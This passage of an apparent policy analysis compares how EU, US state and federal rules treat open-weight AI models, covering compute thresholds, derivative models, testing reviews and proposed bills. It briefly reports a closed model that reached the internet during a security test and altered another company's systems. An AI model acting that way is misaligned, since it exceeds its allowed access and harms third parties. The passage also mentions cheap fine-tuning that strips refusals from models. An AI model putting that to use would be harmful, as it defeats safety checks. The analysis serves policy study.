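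The Commission's most drastic power, under *Article 93*, is to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This has the same weakness, because recalling an open-weight model would leave the downloaded copies in use, though it might discourage law-abiding companies from using them.

A recent amendment shows how lawmakers can write a duty with open releases in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, mainly simplifies and postpones other parts of the Act, but it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems made for the purpose, as well as others that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

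According to the regulation's preamble, a developer who learns that people are getting around the safeguards must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and how it was released, with "open-source releases" given as an example. A developer of open models therefore doesn't have to recall copies it can't reach. Its original safeguards should still withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". How much the ban requires of developers of open image generators will depend on whether a change made in a few minutes with a free tool counts as significant.

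### Who answers for a derivative model

Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a change as large if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and that model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

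For a model like Kimi K3 trained on 16 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million, about 18,000 times fewer. People who publish versions without refusals will therefore almost never have duties as developers under this rule.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the high limit lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden. The limit makes sense for a company teaching a model its product names, but compute measures only how much work a developer did, and a small amount of work can make a model much more dangerous.

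The rule seems to leave the original developer responsible for small modifications. The Commission justifies the limit partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, the developer of an open model in the systemic-risk class needs to test it after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

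The one-third limit is only an indicator of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore act against a modification that fell below the limit but made a model far better at hacking. Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can gain from further training. Because Z.ai trained its own model further, the Commission would treat GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as stages of one model and add up the compute for both.

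A modifier who exceeds the limit has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

### Developers outside the EU

The Act applies to developers anywhere who supply a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. Uploading a model to a public site such as Hugging Face counts as supplying it, and the developer who uploads it is responsible, not the site. Moonshot and Z.ai therefore have the same duties in principle as Mistral, a French developer of open models.

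A developer can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out its model's distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the European market, that company becomes responsible instead, though it will usually know much less than the developer about how the model was trained. The exclusion also doesn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the weights.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which could be very heavy for a start-up. But a fine may be difficult to collect from a company with no office, staff or customers in Europe.

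### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

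On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor held informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports that the replies from more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq's account is more detailed. If Mondaq is right, the larger set of requests concerned the duty to publish a training data summary, from which open-source developers have never been exempt.

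Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests. In October the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Those incidents involved closed models, which, unlike open-weight models, their developer can switch off.

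Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that there is criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement. In the preamble to July's amendments, Parliament and the member states had already urged the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released in the EU before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, into compliance. This extension does not apply to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

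### Objections from both sides

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the exemptions but warns that they are "not blank cheques". Some critics go further and argue that the Act discourages people from contributing to open projects based in Europe. De Gregorio also worries that laws requiring developers to monitor or control later use favour closed models.

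The exemptions largely address the worry about volunteers. A small open-source project has two duties under the general-purpose rules, both about training data, and most people who fine-tune a model have none. Under the Commission's assumptions about chip performance, reaching the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about 5.6 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $11 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A developer with that much to spend can probably afford a safety assessment too.

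De Gregorio's objection is harder to answer. He wants regulators to target specific dangerous capabilities that testers have demonstrated, and to adjust for models that prove more or less dangerous than expected from their compute. This would be fairer to trailing models than a compute threshold, but the tests would have to detect the danger before release.

Safety groups object that the Act still leaves the decision to publish mostly with developers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* repeats *Beyond the Binary*'s proposal for release tiers based on demonstrated safety, and suggests the AI Office's network of evaluators could help develop them. It also points out that the specialised data needed to adapt a model for biological attacks may be harder to get than the model itself, so controlling the data could work better than controlling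 downloads.

Supporters of open models can reply that the EU has little power over a release in China, and that stricter rules might keep law-abiding Europeans from using a model that criminals would download anyway. The Centre accepts much of this. It notes that Chinese models dominate the open-weight field, and wants Europe to prepare for misuse of models it doesn't control, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure and sharing information about attacks.

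It also recommends that governments direct some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing towards European developers of open models. That could make the Act easier to enforce, because a company that depends on European customers can't easily ignore the AI Office.

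## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws on the most powerful AI models. None exempts open-weight models, but all three apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the best Chinese open models appear to have used far less. The main duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill partly because it did not cover smaller models, which all three laws also leave out.

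### The bill California vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test each model before release and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure.

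Before training a model, a developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives. Open-source developers objected that nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so the final bill limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer". That made the duty nearly useless for open models, because a company that had published its weights could have complied by switching off its own servers while every downloaded copy kept running.

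The duty to prevent harm had no such limit, so developers had to take reasonable care that derivative models didn't cause critical harm, even if other people controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy with at least that much compute, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. No released Chinese model is known to have used that much compute in its entire training, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for nearly every version other people made.

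Read literally, the bill covered a fine-tuned copy of a model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out a copy whose refusals had been removed for $200. This was probably a drafting mistake, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

Open-source developers feared that the bill would hold them responsible for what others did with their models, so they would have to foresee misuse or keep the weights private. The bill's supporters could reply that it required only reasonable care, and that a developer who can't recall a model after release has more reason to test it beforehand.

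Wiener narrowed the bill during the summer. He limited the shutdown duty, added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with one for reasonable care. The final version also gave the open-source community a seat on the nine-member board that would have approved changes to the thresholds. Opposition still grew. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024), but it passed the final one 30 to 9 (encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*).

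### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

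Newsom's point about smaller models is good and applies to many open models that trail the frontier. But it is a reason to cover more models, and his veto left California covering none. His point about risky uses is weaker. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi objects that if the law lets developers build dangerous systems and restricts only their use, nobody can enforce those restrictions on users. This is especially true when users have downloaded the weights.

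### The laws that followed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the shutdown duty, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The law is mainly about transparency. Companies must explain how they manage "catastrophic risks", defined as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

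Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments.

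New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million threshold for training costs, but lawmakers replaced it with California's definitions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers.

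| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Financial threshold | $100 million training cost | $500 million revenue for main duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Shutdown duty | For copies the developer controls | No | No | No |
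| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines in the new laws are small. Under SB 1047, the developer of a $100 million model could have faced a $10 million fine for a first violation that caused harm. Under the new laws, a large frontier developer would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

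Illinois's audits could make the published frameworks more believable. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the company. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether a model is safe to publish.

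Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. The laws in California and Illinois do. Such protection could be especially useful for open models because an employee's warning helps most before the weights are public.

### How the laws treat published weights

None of the three laws mentions open weights. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts academic research at the state's universities and a research consortium called Empire AI, but no other developers. All three laws define deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

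The drafters avoided some duties that an open-weight developer couldn't meet. A company's framework has to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but not weights it has already published. Developers also don't have to recall or monitor downloaded copies. Incident reporting is harder for open-weight developers, because the deadline starts when a developer learns of an incident, and they may never learn of one.

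The laws also have no separate rule for derivative models. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model seems to become a frontier developer only if that person uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The laws don't expressly make the original developer responsible for the modified version, but its framework must cover the risks of deployment, which includes letting others modify the model. A large developer of open weights should therefore test its model after hostile fine-tuning, but it could argue that the laws don't require this.

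The laws don't let developers of covered models dismiss their models' help with a biological weapon on the grounds that a closed model gives the same help, which is a common defence of trailing models. Developers can ignore the risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, but not if the source is another general-purpose AI model. The rules on hacking are looser, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This may exclude attacks that a criminal directs closely.

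### How much training reaches the threshold?

The formula for training compute, 6 × active weights × tokens, gives an idea of how high 10²⁶ operations is. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It would reach the threshold at

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is about ten times as much text as Moonshot used for an earlier model. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens and 32 billion active weights, which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Korean developers used even less text for two models in August 2026. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion tokens, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion.

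Even if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on 36 trillion tokens in the first stage, it would have used less than a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The state laws also count reinforcement learning and other later training, but to cross the threshold, Moonshot would have had to use three and a half times as much compute on later training as on the first stage. Kimi K3 is therefore probably exempt, and SB 1047 would probably not have covered it either.

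These laws can cover a company without covering its open model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's law applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI. But the duties concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b almost certainly took less. Even if the model used all 117 billion of its weights on every token, it would have to train on about 140 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Google, Meta and Amazon also have far more than $500 million in revenue, so whether the laws cover their open models depends on how much compute was used to train each one.

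The largest Chinese model known in October 2026 was trained with about a fifth of the computing power set by the threshold, so if training runs grew fourfold each year, a trailing model would cross it in a little over a year. But SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year so that the definition applies to models "at the frontier". If lawmakers keep raising the threshold for that reason, trailing models could stay exempt however capable they become. SB 1047's standard would have suited trailing models better, because it required officials to update the thresholds to cover models posing a significant risk of critical harm.

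### Which developers earn $500 million?

Alibaba, which develops the open Qwen models, is far above the revenue threshold, but the leading Chinese start-ups probably all had revenue well below $500 million in 2025. TechNode's *Kimi's Moonshot AI sees revenue surge* (2026) reported in February that Moonshot's newest model had earned more in 20 days than the company had in all of 2025. By August the start-ups' sales were much higher. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026) and LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), with yuan converted to dollars.

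| Developer | Actual revenue in 2026 | Annualised revenue in August | Over $500 million for 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | About $140 million in the first half | $1.6 billion | Probably |
| Moonshot | Not published | Over $1 billion | Yes, if it meets its forecast |
| MiniMax | $117 million in the first half | $800 million | Close |
| DeepSeek | About $70 million in seven months | Not published | Probably not |

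Annualised revenue is roughly what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, so it can be much higher than actual revenue. Moonshot expects to reach $2 billion in annualised revenue by the end of December. If its sales rise steadily until then, the last four months alone will bring in about $500 million. These projections are rough, partly because, as LatePost notes, Z.ai and MiniMax haven't explained exactly how they calculate their figures.

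The laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so they can be slow to cover a fast-growing company. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its 2025 revenue would have determined whether it counted as a large developer. The delay can last up to a year, which is longer than most estimates of how far open models trail the frontier.

### Does the revenue threshold make sense?

Lawmakers wanted to spare small developers. SB 53's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and an annual audit is a much heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. Revenue and compute are also fairly easy to predict before training, but nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities until it exists.

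But the compute threshold already exempts most small developers. Reaching it would take roughly $110 million of chip time, and a company that can pay that can afford to write a safety framework. The revenue threshold therefore mainly helps companies with rich investors and little revenue. Moonshot was in that position in February 2026, when it was raising more than $700 million just over a month after closing a $500 million funding round.

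Revenue is an especially poor measure of an open model's reach, because people who download the weights pay the developer nothing. DeepSeek's R1 unsettled stock markets in 2025, but LatePost's figures imply that the company's revenue that year was only about $7 million.

Frontier developers with annual revenue below $500 million still have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents. But California and New York fine only large frontier developers for breaking these rules, and the bill passed by the Illinois General Assembly does the same, so a smaller company could ignore the rules at little cost.

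California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. Such models may soon pose that risk through hacking. GLM-5.3 has already built working attacks on Firefox, and none of the three laws appears to cover the model. A better rule would require basic safety tests before anyone publishes a model likely to have dangerous abilities, whatever its developer earns, and require expensive audits only for large companies.

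## The White House testing framework and bills in Congress

The US government has never restricted the publication of model weights, and the voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026 excludes open models. Officials later indicated that they would add open models once those models reach the frontier, but they don't appear to have announced that change by early December. Reaching the frontier is a seriously flawed legal criterion, because a model that always trails by a few months never meets it, however dangerous the model becomes. Several bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, apparently including open ones.

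### Federal policy before 2026

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. NTIA did the study and in July 2024 advised against restricting such models for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence of their risks and prepare to restrict them if the evidence later justified it.

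In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted all models with published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since restricting their export protects very little when anyone can download a better model. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

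President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to encourage open models, partly so that American models would become the standard abroad. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models. Officials settled on all these policies before any open model could attack a company network from start to finish. Kimi K3 did so in a government test a year later.

### A framework that few people have read

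The government became more interested in testing models before release after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold. The National Security Agency (NSA) director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

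Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Public release can come after that. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

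It also makes no distinction between open and closed models, so on its own it would cover an open model that crossed the hacking threshold. The framework, which officials presented to companies on 4 August, introduced the exclusion of open models. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. During a review, developers limit which employees can use the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who has access.

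The White House decided not to publish the framework. Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most open-source developers didn't get a preview. In September a coalition from the left and right was still asking for the text. Without it, someone building an open model can't tell how capable the model can be before it loses the exemption.

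Officials have said little in public about why they left open models out. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the August meeting. The timing fits MacCarthy's explanation but doesn't prove it.

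The framework also depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, but the developers of the best open models are in China. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

### Have open models been added?

The exclusion looked provisional from the start. Mitchell reports that officials at the August meeting told companies they were considering adding open models. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, WIRED reported later that month that the White House was preparing to include open models once they had frontier-level capabilities.

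No public announcement seems to have followed. Officials could have changed a secret framework without announcing it, but it still might not have covered any open model yet, since the leading ones trailed closed models by months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model and the one most likely to go through a voluntary American review, was nearly six months behind.

Much also depends on how officials define the frontier. GLM-5.3 had caught up with closed models at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, so officials could have classed it as either at the frontier or behind it.

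On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor.

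The reported terms do not distinguish between open and closed models. They apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Nvidia and Meta have both published weights. An open developer can monitor a model during training as well as any other developer, but after release it can monitor only the copies on its own servers. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor would assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company could pass that audit and still publish weights that help an attacker.

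*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force later gave developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. The deadline doesn't appear to add any duty specific to open weights, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

### What distance from the frontier misses

The best argument for testing only frontier models is that only they can surprise the government. Semafor's *View* argues that the real purpose of the reviews is to give officials time to prepare for what is coming, since nobody can certify a model as safe. Officials learn much less from testing a model that trails by four months, because they have already seen similar abilities in a closed one. They can also download a published model and test it without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

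A criterion based on the frontier also spares universities and small companies from reviews that would probably find nothing new. It adjusts as models improve, which partly addresses Cairncross's worry about obsolete rules.

But the criterion can fail completely if open models keep improving while staying behind closed ones. In an invented example, models that score 60 can break into ordinary company networks without help. The best closed model gains 10 points every four months, and open models reach the same scores four months later.

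| Month | Best closed model | Best open model | Has the open model reached the frontier? | Can it break in unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | No | No |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 80 | 70 | No | Yes |
| 12 | 90 | 80 | No | Yes |

The open model never qualifies for review. Cutting the lag to one month wouldn't change that, since it would still be behind. A threshold based on hacking ability, like the one in the June order, would cover the open model from month 4.

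Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) rightly warns that the exemption could become hard to defend if open models approach the hacking ability of closed ones. In the example, it is already hard to defend in month 4, when the gap is 10 points.

An absolute threshold could delay an American model for a month even if a more capable one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is already available for download. That delay would do little to protect anyone. It would make more sense to review an open model only if it crosses the threshold and is more capable than the best open model already published. The January 2025 export rule similarly exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Regulators would still have to watch the cumulative rise in risk.

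### Why 30 days matter more for open weights

If a tester finds a problem in a closed model on day 31, the developer can still add a filter or take the model offline. With an open model, the review is the developer's last chance to make a change that reaches every user.

A month can also matter to defenders. If they need five months to prepare and start when the closed model comes out, but a comparable open model follows after four months, they finish one month late.

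A 30-day review of the closed model could close that gap by letting them start a month before its release. Holding back the open model for 30 days would also close it, by lengthening the lag to five months. Doing both would leave a month to spare. But these gains depend on the government passing on what it learns. The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, which could use classified test results to get flaws repaired.

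If the defence is a vaccine that takes two years, one month makes almost no difference. The review then helps mainly if it can lead to a decision not to publish, and under the voluntary framework the developer makes that decision.

Reviews of open models would also need different tests. It makes sense to test the company's filters and account controls for a closed model, but testers of an open model need to remove its refusals and fine-tune it for hacking or biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Thirty days is not long for that work, which takes computing power, specialist data and staff.

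### MacCarthy's case for inclusion

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a company should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes the weights. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let the model reach the internet, and it then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after putting the model on sale. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt 1.2 from the tests given to 1.1.

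The example is persuasive because the company and its methods are the same in both cases. If anything, the open version needs more testing, because Meta couldn't withdraw it after a similar incident.

Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through distillation and fine-tuning. This answer is weak because distillation produces a different and usually less capable model, and a closed developer can end a customer's access to fine-tuning. A better answer is that the review can measure what the model does without its safeguards, so it is useful even if every attacker removes them.

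Critics also doubt that the government could enforce a ban on a model that failed testing. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers from using the model while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun control disarms only the law-abiding. He points out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach.

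Pressure on American hosts would work best against models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves, and much less well against models that fit on a gaming computer. Foreign governments and well-funded criminals would also keep their copies if a model were banned after publication. Reviewing the model before release avoids this problem, but only if the developer cooperates or is subject to US law.

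MacCarthy proposes requiring Chinese developers to comply in order to access the American market, and seeking an agreement with Beijing. China's draft export controls would give Beijing a way to hold back dangerous releases, so such an agreement could have some effect. But a condition on market access would not directly stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights at home, and copies would soon reach the United States.

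Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that exempting open models could help Chinese companies, since American developers of closed models go through a review that Chinese rivals with open models avoid. Including open models in a voluntary scheme might not remove that advantage, because American developers would submit their models and Chinese developers probably wouldn't.

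Developers of closed models also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, and his company competes with cheap open ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Their commercial interest is a good reason to keep them from writing the rules, but it doesn't answer MacCarthy's point about Meta.

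On balance, MacCarthy's argument is strong for capable models from American companies but much weaker for Chinese models, which are currently the more capable open models.

### Five bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to replace or extend the voluntary framework. Hashim and colleagues describe three of them, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, as the serious proposals for frontier models. They mention no exemption for open weights in any of the three. The table adds two other proposals.

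| Bill | Requirement before release | Who does the testing | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans and outside review, but no binding federal safety standards | Licensed independent organisations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent organisations | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes |
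| American AI Security Act | A 30-day review, with a possible 30-day extension | NSA | Usually |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | None | Commerce Department studies foreign models | No |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its effect on trailing models depends on which developers it covers, and accounts of that differ. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a company's duties would depend on what its system can do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that audits and assessments would depend on the company's revenue and resources. A test based on what a system can do would suit open models much better, because revenue is a poor guide to their reach, as it is in the state laws.

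As introduced, the bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That wording fits a model about to escape control better than an open release that slowly makes attacks cheaper. The original version would also have overridden state laws on frontier models. Trahan's November revision would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

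The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system for advanced models. The regulator would decide before a model is published, which is the right time for open weights. A mistaken approval would be more serious for an open model than for a closed one, because revoking the licence later wouldn't retrieve the copies. A sensible regulator would therefore ask for more evidence before approving an open release, even if the law treated open and closed models alike.

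The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, which could reveal a danger months before anyone had to decide whether to release the weights. The commerce secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

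The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could be too broad for open weights, because a developer might have to pay for an accident caused by a modified copy it had never seen, depending on how the final text treats derivative models. It could also be too narrow. If a criminal orders a model to attack a hospital, the attack is intended, so the rule may not cover the misuse that worries people most about open weights.

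Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If open models stayed four months behind closed ones, they would then match closed models released 14 months after the bill became law. The emergency powers would start much sooner, but someone would still have to recognise the danger before the weights were public.

The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary 30-day review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access before a model's initial release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The reviews would be broader than the June order's benchmark, covering chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead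 if the agency missed its deadline. That exception is tolerable for closed models, which officials can keep testing after release, but if an overworked agency missed the deadline for an open-weight model, the release could not be undone.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, from the Republican representative Gabe Evans, would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models. The department would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks that include weak safeguards and help with biological weapons, and compare them with American models, according to the Office of Congressman Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill therefore treats open models differently by nationality, which makes sense for risks such as censorship. But an American model that helps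 someone make a virus is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and the bill as described doesn't require a similar assessment of American models.

A sixth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, which is impossible for downloaded copies. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would therefore exclude new open models without mentioning them, because they would have no earnings from the previous year.

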